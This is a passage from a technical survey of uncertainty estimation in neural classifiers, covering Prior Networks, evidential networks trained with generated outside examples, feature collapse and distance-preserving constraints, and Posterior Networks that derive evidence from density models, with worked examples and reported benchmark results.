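A harder version added heavy noise to the images, which made the digits difficult to tell apart. The ordinary network's entropy then scored only 58.4. The Prior Network scored 99.8 with differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. With mutual information it scored 22.3, far worse than guessing.

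### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first. For a target t and a network output q, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \int t(\mathbf{p}) \log \frac{t(\mathbf{p})}{q(\mathbf{p})}\, d\mathbf{p}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \int q(\mathbf{p}) \log \frac{q(\mathbf{p})}{t(\mathbf{p})}\, d\mathbf{p}$$

Both are zero when q equals t, so the choice between them doesn't matter at points where all the labels agree. At the boundary point, the labels conflict. If the target adds β = 30 to the labelled class's parameter, half the examples there have the target (31, 1) and half have (1, 31), so no single output matches both.

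The 2018 loss uses the forward direction, which becomes very large if q is close to zero anywhere that t is not, so the best output must cover both targets. For these numbers, its parameters are about (0.29, 0.29), which a Prior Network can produce because it computes parameters as exponentials of its scores. Most of the density lies near certainty for one class or the other, and the parameters sum to 0.57, less than the flat distribution's 2. Mutual information is 0.59 bits at the boundary point and 0.28 at the remote point, so the boundary point appears less familiar. This probably explains the score of 22.3 on noisy digits. Differential entropy avoids the problem because it is highest for the flat distribution.

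Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, switched to the reverse KL divergence. The best output then averages the targets' parameters, which gives (16, 16) at the boundary point and an uncertainty mass of 0.0625, close to the goal. On CIFAR-10, the switch cut the error rate from 14.7 to 7.5 per cent, compared with 8.0 for an ordinary network. With CIFAR-100 as the outside examples, the network's detection score was 98.2 on photographs of house numbers and 95.7 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. An ensemble of five networks scored 89.5 and 90.3.

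Malinin and Gales set β by hand, to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for handwritten digits.

### Generating outside examples close to the data

Choosing outside examples by hand is difficult for images because there are so many possibilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) generates these examples from the training data. It also connects evidence to data density, which Sensoy and colleagues' 2018 method did not.

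Each class score $f_k$ acts as the output of a yes-or-no classifier that separates the examples of class k from the outside examples. Let $P_k$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of these two sets, and let σ be the function that turns a score into a probability, σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The main loss is

$$-\sum_k \Big( \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\log \sigma(f_k)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}[\log(1 - \sigma(f_k))] \Big)$$

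At each input, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(f_k) = P_k/(P_k + P_{\text{out}})$. Rearranging gives $\exp(f_k) = P_k/P_{\text{out}}$, and this ratio is the evidence for class k. An input where crosses are ten times as dense as outside examples gets evidence of 10 for "cross". The density of circles doesn't affect this ratio, so the boundary point can have strong evidence for both classes.

A further penalty discourages uneven evidence among the wrong classes. With two classes it is always zero, because only one class is wrong.

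The outside examples come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and then reconstructs it. Images with similar content tend to have similar codes. Generation works as follows:

1. Encode a training image.
2. Use a small generator network to choose how much random noise to add to each number in the code.
3. Decode the altered code into a new image.
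4. Train one discriminator, a network that separates real from generated items, on the codes, and another on the images.
5. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator for codes fails and the discriminator for images succeeds.

The altered code has to resemble a real one, which keeps the new image close to the data, but the image itself has to be recognisably artificial. These two requirements replace a manual choice of noise level. With too little noise, the network would be trained to report zero evidence for a normal training image, and with too much, it would learn little from the image. The generator starts from each training image separately to avoid producing only a few kinds of outside example. However, such autoencoders tend to blur images, so the image discriminator might succeed by detecting blur rather than unfamiliar content.

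Accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs was the same as in 2018. When the researchers altered digits to cause mistakes, entropy rose to its maximum as accuracy fell. They also trained networks on five of the ten classes in each collection and tested whether uncertainty could identify images from the other five. The detection score for digits was 96.5, slightly below the 96.6 for the method of Lee and colleagues. The score for photographs was 77.5, the best of the seven methods compared.

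Sensoy and colleagues again measured uncertainty by entropy. Their network misclassified 17 per cent of the familiar photographs. Its predictions for those photographs tended to have high entropy, which made the photographs harder to separate from unfamiliar images.

### Separate targets for outsiders and boundaries

In *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019) add two rewards to the squared-error loss, one for high uncertainty mass on examples from outside the training data and one for high dissonance on examples near a class boundary. To find the boundary examples, they look up each training image's ten nearest neighbours by comparing raw pixels, then select the 500 images whose neighbours' labels conflict most.

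With two classes and equal evidence e for each, dissonance is e/(e + 1). The reward therefore increases the evidence at the boundary point, where the 2018 penalty reduced it. But the reward keeps rising with e, so the evidence never settles at the number of neighbours.

The classifiers were trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with ships and trucks as outside examples, and tested on dogs, frogs and horses. The uncertainty reward made the predicted probabilities for these unfamiliar animals clearly more even. The dissonance reward alone made little difference, and the two together worked best.

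Their paper also proposes matching each output to a Dirichlet distribution computed from the labels of a fixed number of nearest neighbours. None of the networks they compared used this term. It also wouldn't provide a count, because every training example would get the same total.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* keeps the reward for high uncertainty mass and generates the outside examples with a Wasserstein generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator until the generated images resemble real ones. The Wasserstein version measures the difference between the two distributions as the smallest average distance that samples must move to turn one into the other. The generated images start far from the data and move closer. The classifier trains on them throughout, so its outside examples cover many distances. Training stops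 when the Wasserstein distance levels off, because the classifier might otherwise forget the distant examples.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, uncertainty mass scored 99.5 and entropy 98.6. In the same test, entropy scored 75.0 for the 2018 evidential network and 84.0 for the 2020 method. Uncertainty mass was also very low on familiar images that the network misclassified, so it separated these mistakes from unfamiliar inputs.

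### Whether a shell of examples is enough

No finite set of outside examples covers everything outside the data, and a poor choice can worsen detection of other outside inputs. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outside examples, its detection score for house numbers rose from 46.6 to 99.9, but its score for TinyImageNet, which was not used in training, fell from 39.6 to 31.8. When they instead trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outside examples, the score for TinyImageNet rose from 64.6 to 100.

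Varied photographs are not always enough. A Prior Network that Malinin and Gales trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as outside examples, scored 57.8 on CIFAR-10, while an ensemble scored 76.5. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) notes that such training often works in practice but cannot guarantee low confidence.

Lee and colleagues reply that outside examples close to the data may be enough, because their effect could spread outwards. They illustrated this with two clusters in the plane and 100 outside points. When they scattered the points over a square from −50 to 50, the network remained overconfident near the clusters. When they confined the points to a square from −20 to 20, the network was confident only around the labelled data, and this held across the larger square. The 2019 Prior Network experiment with three overlapping clusters also supports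 this. Its outside examples formed a thin shell, and mutual information was low among the data and high outside.

The remote point is a harder test because it can be much further away. In the earlier example, with crosses at 1 and circles at −1, suppose we add outside examples at 1.5 and −1.5. Suppose also that the score for crosses is 30·max(0, x) − 90·max(0, x − 1) and ReLU turns it into evidence. The evidence is 30 at the crosses and zero at 1.5. Beyond 1.5 the score keeps falling, so the evidence stays at zero however far right the input moves, which is what Lee and colleagues hope the shell will achieve.

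Adding 120·max(0, x − 2) to the score changes nothing at any training or outside example, so the loss stays the same. But at x = 10, the evidence is now 450 and the uncertainty mass is 0.004. The shell makes evidence fall at the edge of the data but doesn't prevent it from rising again farther out.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) similarly concluded in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the softmax method of Lee and colleagues still produces arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

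Changing the network's structure can help when adding more examples can't. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose score grows larger than the others far from the training data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes there.

A network can also be too confident in a gap inside the data. Suppose one class has clusters at 0 and 10, and the outside examples lie at −1 and 11. A network can output evidence of 30 everywhere from 0 to 10 and still fit every example. The input 5 then has an uncertainty mass of only 0.06, although the nearest training example is five units away. Outside examples at 1 and 9 would probably fix this, but someone must first decide that the space between the clusters is a gap, which is the same choice as setting the width of a kernel.

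*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) surrounds each class separately instead of the whole dataset. This should help with gaps between classes, but may leave a gap between two clusters of the same class. The 2020 method perturbs individual examples, so it can surround each cluster. However, its code discriminator penalises codes that fall where no real ones occur, which may keep outside examples out of a wide gap.

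When the data has many dimensions, even the shell is too large to cover. With 256 features, it would take $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, outside examples to have one for every combination of high and low values. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* also disputes that nearby examples are enough, and describes close and distant ones as "equally important".

### Where the data end and how much lies inside

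If training with outside examples succeeds, so that evidence falls to zero everywhere beyond the data, a Prior Network with β = 30 and the reverse divergence gives the right output at the remote point. But it still assigns the same evidence to a region with three crosses as to a region with thirty, as the penalised cross-entropy in the previous section did.

Density can affect the evidence only where real and outside examples overlap. Suppose a region contains a share f of the real examples, all of one class, and a share g of the outside examples. If the loss weights the two sets equally, the Prior Network's best total evidence is βf/(f + g), because the reverse divergence averages the targets. If the data contain only that class, the 2020 method's evidence for it is f/g. The table compares a sparse region (f = 0.1 per cent) with a dense one (f = 1 per cent).

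| Outside examples in these regions | Prior Network: sparse, dense | 2020 method: sparse, dense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 30 | no limit, no limit |
| In proportion to the real examples | 15, 15 | 1, 1 |
| 0.1 per cent in each | 15, 27 | 1, 10 |

The dense region gets more evidence only when the outside examples are spread evenly. Sensoy and colleagues generate their outside examples from the training images, so these examples tend to be more numerous where the data are. They also train the generator to keep the outside examples distinguishable from real images, which removes the overlap required for a finite density ratio. Examples can be spread evenly in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions almost none would land among the data.

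Even when the outside examples are evenly spread, f is a share of the training set, not a number of examples. If a developer collects ten times as much data from the same source, every region will contain ten times as many training examples, but f and the evidence will stay the same.

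## In which space training data counts as similar

Counting similar training examples requires a definition of "similar". A developer defines it by choosing a representation φ of the inputs and a distance between representations. In the kernel count, the distance from an input x to a stored example $x_i$ is then $\lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i) \rVert$, so φ determines which examples lie within the kernel's width. Kaplan and colleagues doubted that the raw data would work as the representation, and a simple picture shows why.

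### Distance between pixels

A black image with a white vertical line, one pixel wide and twenty tall, can represent the digit 1. Moving the line one pixel to the right turns twenty pixels black and twenty white. If black is 0 and white is 1, the distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. Adding six white pixels to the left of the original line's top turns the 1 into a 7, but the distance from the original image is only √6, or about 2.4.

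By pixel distance, the 1 is much closer to a 7 than to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. With a kernel width of 2, the stored 7 adds 0.47 to the evidence for "seven", while the stored, shifted 1 adds 0.007 to the evidence for "one".

Most image networks reduce this problem by applying the same small filters at every position, which makes their features less sensitive to where an object is. Training on labels also makes features less sensitive to anything that doesn't help separate the classes. This helps when the ignored variation is irrelevant, but a network can't learn from labels for the known classes which variation would reveal a new kind of input.

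### Feature collapse

A network may give an unfamiliar input the same features as its training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse. In the paper's example, each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. The input (1, 1000) is extremely unusual, but a network that keeps only $x_1$ treats it the same as (1, 0).

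With 1,000 training examples and a kernel width of 0.1, the expected total evidence is as follows.

| Feature space | Ordinary input (1, 0): evidence, uncertainty mass | Unfamiliar input (1, 1000): evidence, uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 6.0, 0.25 | 0, 1 |
| $x_1$ only | 60.7, 0.03 | 60.7, 0.03 |

Classification can be equally accurate in both spaces. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) reports the same problem on a small two-dimensional dataset, where some networks had collapsed features and others did not, despite equal test accuracy.

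Whether the network should ignore $x_2$ depends on what $x_2$ measures. As van Amersfoort and his co-authors point out, a value of 1,000 should probably raise an alarm if the coordinates are medical measurements, but the network is right to ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The labelled examples could be identical in both cases.

Some training objectives encourage collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that pass their features to a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similarity to known points and becomes less certain away from them. The training objective includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity k, ignoring noise, the determinant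 is 1 − k². It falls to zero as their features merge, so training can reduce the penalty by moving the examples' features closer together. In a test with two clusters in the plane, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters was mapped onto one of them.

### Keeping distances in proportion

The usual remedy is to require feature distances to stay within fixed multiples of input distances. For every pair of inputs,

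$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2$$

Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out exact collapse, because the features of (1, 0) and (1, 1000) must be at least $1000 L_1$ apart. The upper bound stops small input changes, such as noise, from moving the features far. The upper bound alone does not prevent collapse, since the map that keeps only $x_1$ satisfies it with $L_2 = 1$.

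A very small $L_1$ doesn't protect much either. The map $(x_1, 0.00001\,x_2)$ loses no information and satisfies both bounds, but it puts the unfamiliar input only 0.01 away from (1, 0). With a kernel width of 0.1, that input's evidence is 60.4, almost the same as under complete collapse.

A tight pair of bounds has the opposite drawback of preserving the faults of the input distance. In the pixel example, the features of the shifted 1 must be at least $6.3 L_1$ from the original's, and those of the 7 can be at most $2.4 L_2$ away. For the shifted 1 to be closer than the 7, $L_2$ must be more than 2.6 times $L_1$. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) similarly notes that the constraint depends on a fixed distance measure, which can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

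### Gradient penalties in DUQ

The 2020 method of van Amersfoort and his co-authors, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), learns a central point in feature space for each class. A kernel turns the input's distance from each centre into a similarity $K_c$ between zero and one, and an input with low similarity to every centre counts as uncertain. To discourage collapse, training adds the penalty

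$$\lambda \left( \left\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \right\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The gradient measures how quickly the total similarity changes as the input changes. The penalty pushes the gradient's length towards one, which discourages both too little and too much sensitivity to the input.

The penalty does not guarantee either bound, because it is only one term in the loss and training applies it only at the training inputs. It also constrains the length of the gradient but not its direction. For example, a function equal to $x_1$ has a gradient of length one everywhere, so its penalty is zero, but it ignores $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse remains mathematically possible and call their explanation of the benefit speculative.

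The penalty nevertheless helped in the main test, which used CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar images and house numbers as unfamiliar ones. It raised DUQ's detection score from 86.1 to 92.7 but lowered accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent. An ordinary softmax network scored 90.6 for detection, so DUQ beat it only with the penalty. The benefit was less clear with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones. A small penalty raised the score from 94.8 to 95.5, but one ten times as strong lowered it to 93.2.

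Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that DUQ also has trouble with a point on the boundary between two classes. Such an ambiguous input can be far from both class centres, so it looks like an input far from the training data. A network can avoid this by placing the centres of overlapping classes close together, but DUQ has no formal way to tell uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to unfamiliarity.

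### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, build the constraint into the network instead. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), uses residual blocks, which add their input to the output of a small subnetwork g. A block therefore computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below one, it can cancel at most a share α of the difference between two inputs:

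$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le (1+\alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Each additional block multiplies the bounds by the same factors. With twelve blocks and α = 0.1, feature distances stay between 0.28 and 3.1 times the input distances. With α = 0.6, the range is 0.000017 to 281, so an input 1,000 units from the data could end up 0.017 units from it in feature space.

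SNGP limits α by controlling the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this norm at every training step and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a limit c. ReLU never stretches distances, so setting c below one guarantees both bounds for a single-layer subnetwork.

Real networks often break the conditions for this guarantee:

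- Developers tune c on validation data, and the lower bound disappears if c reaches one.
- The proof requires inputs and features to have the same number of dimensions, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, state. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but the 2021 network of van Amersfoort and his co-authors reduces it to 640 features. Liu and Padhy's group call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable".
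- Networks usually also contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features, and SNGP's limit does not cover it. In trained networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found such layers that could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. They extended the limit to these layers, which secures only the upper bound.

For most image classifiers, residual connections and spectral normalisation encourage features to preserve distances but don't guarantee it. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) applied spectral normalisation to networks that output Dirichlet distributions. They say it bounds feature distance by input distance, which is again only the upper bound.

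Preserving distances also doesn't ensure that a classifier's confidence reflects how many training examples are nearby. Liu and colleagues call a classifier distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the average squared distance to the training data. With equal numbers of crosses at 1 and circles at −1, that average is 2 at either group but only 1 at the midpoint, so a classifier that followed the definition literally would be most certain where it has no examples.

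SNGP's Gaussian process is more sensible than the definition, but the approximation SNGP uses has a related fault. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data, van Amersfoort and his co-authors found that SNGP was very uncertain in the gap after training on 1,000 points. After training on a million points, with the gap still empty, it was about as certain there as among the data.

Mukhoti and his co-authors replaced the specialised output layers with a simpler procedure, deep deterministic uncertainty. They train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fit a density model to its features to judge how familiar an input is. The procedure adds no other guarantee about distances. It scored 97.9 at distinguishing familiar CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar images of house numbers, compared with 94.0 for SNGP and 97.7 for an ensemble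 of five networks. The feature space may therefore matter more than the specialised output layer.

### Reconstruction terms and reversible networks

Another approach trains a second network to reconstruct the input from its features and adds the reconstruction error to the loss. Perfect reconstruction of the training examples would guarantee that no two different examples share the same features, but this guarantee would not extend to inputs outside the training data.

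In the two-coordinate example, suppose no training example has $x_2$ above 4. The network could keep $x_1$ and replace $x_2$ with

$$x_2 - 2\max(0,\, x_2 - 4) + \max(0,\, x_2 - 8)$$

This equals $x_2$ up to 4, falls back to zero at 8 and stays there. The training examples can all be reconstructed exactly, but (1, 1000) still has the same features as (1, 0).

Reversible networks, whose layers all have exact inverses, can guarantee both bounds, but they can't reduce the number of dimensions, so they use a lot of memory. The DUQ paper reports that one gave good results on a two-dimensional dataset but did not give both high accuracy and good uncertainty on data with many dimensions. The paper concludes that reducing dimensions is an important part of why such classifiers work.

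### Whether the constraints help

The largest reported gains come from comparisons that change more than one thing. In the 2021 study of Gaussian processes on network features, one method's detection score was 49.8 (no better than guessing) without the constraint and 95.9 with it. But the unconstrained version also used an older design without residual connections, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues also compared different designs, and they accept that residual connections alone may explain part of their good results.

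The SNGP experiments allow a cleaner comparison because every version uses the same residual network. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection, where a perfect score is 100.

| Version | CIFAR-10, house numbers unfamiliar | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 unfamiliar | CIFAR-100, house numbers unfamiliar | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.1 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
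| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 74.6 |
| Both | 99.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 80.1 |

For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, the two changes helped only when combined. That fits the theory, since features that preserve distances are of little use to an output layer that doesn't use distance. The combination also helped on a text test in which a chatbot had to recognise requests outside its 150 services. The detection score was 89.7 for an ordinary language network, 94.1 with the Gaussian process alone and 96.9 with both changes.

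*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) reports less encouraging results. In its experiments, reconstruction terms did not prevent collapse, and they brought small gains on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-100. Residual connections with spectral normalisation reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The combination improved detection on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or medical images.

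The constraint also made classification less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. In one test, networks trained on ordinary digits had to classify coloured ones. Because the constraint forces a network to preserve colour in its features, the new colours are easier to detect, but they can also make the digit harder to classify.

### Pulling each class together

CenterLoss, a common addition to classifier training, penalises the distance between each example's features and the average for its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested its effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier that detects unfamiliar images mainly by their distance from the class averages. The average detection score across house numbers, selected CIFAR-100 classes and random noise was 93.7 with CenterLoss and 94.8 without it. Classification accuracy was slightly higher with CenterLoss, at 93.4 per cent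 compared with 93.1 per cent without it.

The difference in detection could be due to chance. Ray ran the version with CenterLoss with five random seeds and got scores from 92.1 to 94.5, but ran the version without it only once. He suggests that tight clusters squeeze the space between classes or distort the estimate of their spread, but did not test either explanation.

The argument against tight clusters is stronger when the goal is to count similar training examples. Suppose a class contains 5,000 dogs, only three of them from a rare breed. If training pulls every dog to the same point, a new dog of that breed gets an evidence count of 5,000 instead of about three. The features may still separate dogs from everything else, but they no longer show which breeds are rare in the training data. DUQ's main loss also pulls examples towards a class centre, and the DUQ paper suggests that this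 may be why the gradient penalty made such a difference on CIFAR-10.

### Features from pretrained networks

Developers often start from a network already trained on a larger dataset. This can reduce collapse without any explicit constraint. If the earlier labels depend on $x_2$, the network has to keep that coordinate to predict them, even if the later task doesn't depend on it.

Charpentier and colleagues compared several ways of pretraining a 50-layer residual network before training it to classify CIFAR-100 and report its uncertainty. They averaged the scores for detecting unfamiliar images over five image collections. Pretraining on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied than CIFAR-100, raised the score of a Gaussian-process method from 80.0 to 90.2 and that of a density-based method from 85.8 to 89.1. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself raised the Gaussian-process score only to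 81.7 and lowered the density-based score to 76.9.

In the ImageNet result, one of the five "unfamiliar" collections, STL-10, takes its pictures from ImageNet, so the pretrained network may already have seen some of them. They are unfamiliar only relative to the labelled CIFAR-100 examples. This is the right comparison for the 2018 goal, because the count should include only examples labelled for the current task. Pretraining may give a better space for counting those examples, but the features may still lose a difference that neither the pretraining labels nor the task labels required.

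### Different spaces give different counts

Even without collapse, reasonable feature spaces can give the same input different neighbours. Suppose a training set contains forty colour photographs of cats and forty pencil drawings of dogs, and the new input is a pencil drawing of a cat. The input is close to the cat photographs in a feature space that reflects the animal's shape, and close to the dog drawings in one that reflects the picture's style. In a space where both shape and style must match, it is close to neither group.

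| Feature space | Nearby examples | Beliefs in cat, dog | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 40 cats | 0.95, 0 | 0.05 |
| Style | 40 dogs | 0, 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Shape and style | none | 0, 0 | 1 |

All three opinions are correct about the number of nearby examples. The amount of nearby data is undefined for this drawing until someone chooses a space. The training labels don't determine which space to choose, because shape and style both predict them perfectly.

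Which inputs count as similar can also depend on the layer of the network. Early layers tend to respond to texture and colour, and later ones to the kind of object. Ray's classifier normally uses features from both. When he kept only the last layer, the detection score for house numbers fell from 91.6 to 89.9, while the score for unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes stayed at about 90. These were also single runs, but the pattern is plausible because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in texture as well as subject.

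The right space depends on what the classifier is for. A zoologist sorting field sketches needs a space in which a drawing of a cat counts as similar to the many cats in the training data. A hospital checking whether its scans resemble those used in training may need a space in which scans from a different scanner count as unfamiliar, even when the anatomy is ordinary.

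## Computing evidence from estimated data density

Counting the training examples near an input in a chosen feature space requires storing them all. A density model avoids this storage by using a function, fitted to the training data, that gives the share of the data per unit of length, area or volume at each point. Multiplying this density by the number of training examples gives a pseudo-count, which can serve as evidence.

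### Posterior Networks

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, built a classifier on this idea. It processes an input in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input into a short list of numbers z, its latent position. The default length is six.
2. For each class c, a separate density model gives the density p(z | c) of that class's training examples at z.
3. Multiplying this density by $N_c$, the number of training examples in the class, gives the evidence $e_c = N_c\, p(z \mid c)$.
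4. Adding one to each evidence value gives the Dirichlet parameters.

The density models are normalising flows, which start with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and reshape it through a series of reversible transformations. The density formula corrects for how much each transformation stretches space, so the density integrates to one. The flows add 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million parameters in one of the encoders.

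Since the density integrates to one, the evidence for a class integrates to $N_c$ over the latent space. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget, because more evidence in one place leaves less for everywhere else. If the latent space is a line and a class has 100 examples, its evidence can be 30 or more over a total length of at most 3.3 units. A network that outputs evidence directly has no such limit, so the evidence in an earlier example could reach 3,000 far from all the data.

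The budget applies to latent positions, not inputs, so it doesn't prevent feature collapse. An unfamiliar input that the encoder places in the middle of a class gets that class's full evidence. The budget also limits only the total evidence over the latent space, not the evidence at any one point. If all 100 examples in a class lie evenly within an interval of length 0.01, the density there is 100 and the evidence is 10,000, a hundred times the number of examples.

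Training may well push the network in that direction. The encoder and the flows learn together by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\psi(S_i) - \psi(\alpha_{i,c_i}) - \lambda H_i\Big]$$

where $c_i$ is the correct class of example i and $H_i$ is the entropy of its Dirichlet distribution. Apart from a constant, minus the entropy equals the divergence from the flat distribution, so this is the penalised cross-entropy again, whose best total evidence at every training input is 1/λ. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to $10^{-5}$, which makes the target 100,000. Their CIFAR-10 training set had about 3,600 images per class. If a class forms a Gaussian cluster in six dimensions, shrinking its standard deviation to 0.23 in each dimension is enough to bring the evidence at its centre to about 98,000.

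### Why a density is not a count

Suppose the latent space is a line with 100 examples of class A, normally distributed around −2, and 100 of class B around 2, both with a standard deviation of one. Suppose also the density models are perfect. At −2, the density of class A is 0.399, so its evidence is 39.9. Class B adds 0.01, and the uncertainty mass is 2/41.9, or 0.048.

Recording the same measurements in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies every input by ten. The data then spread over ten times the length, so every density falls to a tenth of its value.

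| Input, original units | Evidence for A, B | Uncertainty mass | Evidence after multiplying by ten | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 39.9, 0.01 | 0.048 | 3.99, 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 5.4, 5.4 | 0.156 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0, 0.0000006 | nearly 1 | 0, 0.00000006 | nearly 1 |

In the original units, uncertainty is low for the input among the examples of class A, somewhat higher for the one between the classes, and almost complete for the remote one, as seems right. But changing the units raises the uncertainty mass at −2 from 0.048 to 0.33 and lowers the dissonance at 0 from 0.84 to 0.35, although the examples and their order along the line are the same. With six latent dimensions, multiplying the coordinates by ten would divide the evidence by a million.

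A count doesn't depend on units, but a density is a number of examples per unit of volume. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, make the related point that a density is not a probability until one integrates it over a region. The remedy is to choose a neighbourhood around the input and multiply by its volume v:

$$e_c = N_c\, p(z \mid c)\, v$$

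For an interval of length 1 around −2, this gives 39.9 examples, close to the exact expected number of 38.3. After the change of units, the same interval has length 10, so the estimate is still 3.99 × 10 = 39.9. Posterior Networks leave out v, which is the same as setting it to 1 in whatever units the encoder produces.

Choosing v is equivalent to choosing a kernel width. In d dimensions, the Gaussian kernel count described earlier equals the number of examples, times the density estimated with that kernel, times a volume of $(h\sqrt{2\pi})^d$. In one dimension, a width of h = 0.4 gives a volume of almost exactly one. Zhao and colleagues removed this volume by dividing their kernel by $h\sqrt{2\pi}$.

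In many dimensions, a small change in the size of the neighbourhood greatly changes its volume. If the neighbourhood is a cube, making its sides 1 per cent longer increases the volume by 6 per cent in six dimensions, but multiplies it by about 580 in 640 dimensions. To choose a meaningful volume for 640 features, a developer would therefore have to know to within 1 per cent how far "nearby" extends.

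### Ablations and comparison with Prior Networks

Charpentier and colleagues tested their method with parts removed one at a time, using a dataset of electric-motor examples with 49 measurements each. They kept two of the eleven classes out of training to serve as unfamiliar inputs. To measure how well each version detected these, they ranked inputs by total evidence and computed the area under the precision–recall curve.

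| Version | Accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| No density models | 55.4 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 96.6 | 82.6 |
| Density fitted after training the encoder | 98.4 | 71.8 |
| The same, without batch normalisation | 15.1 | 56.7 |

The density models made the largest difference to detection. Batch normalisation, which rescales each latent coordinate to a standard spread, was essential when the densities came afterwards. The researchers suggest that it keeps latent positions near the regions where the flows place density. It also fixes the overall scale of the latent space, though each class can still shrink within it.

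Joint training was not always better. On a smaller dataset of image regions, fitting the densities afterwards raised the detection score from 98.1 to 99.9 but lowered accuracy from 96.5 to 93.9 per cent.

The comparison with Prior Networks used ordinary unfamiliar images as well as images whose pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1. The latter lie far outside the range of the training data and can occur when someone forgets a preprocessing step. The next table gives the results for networks trained on handwritten digits. One Prior Network had random noise as its outside examples, and the other had images of clothing.

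| Unfamiliar images | Prior Network, noise | Prior Network, clothing | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 53.8 | 78.1 | 94.6 |
| Clothing | 72.2 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Japanese characters, out of range | 8.9 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Clothing, out of range | 9.0 | 87.5 | 100 |

The out-of-range images have the same shapes as the others, but their pixel values are 255 times as large. Evidence that a network outputs directly can keep growing as pixel values increase, but a density eventually falls if the latent position keeps moving outwards.

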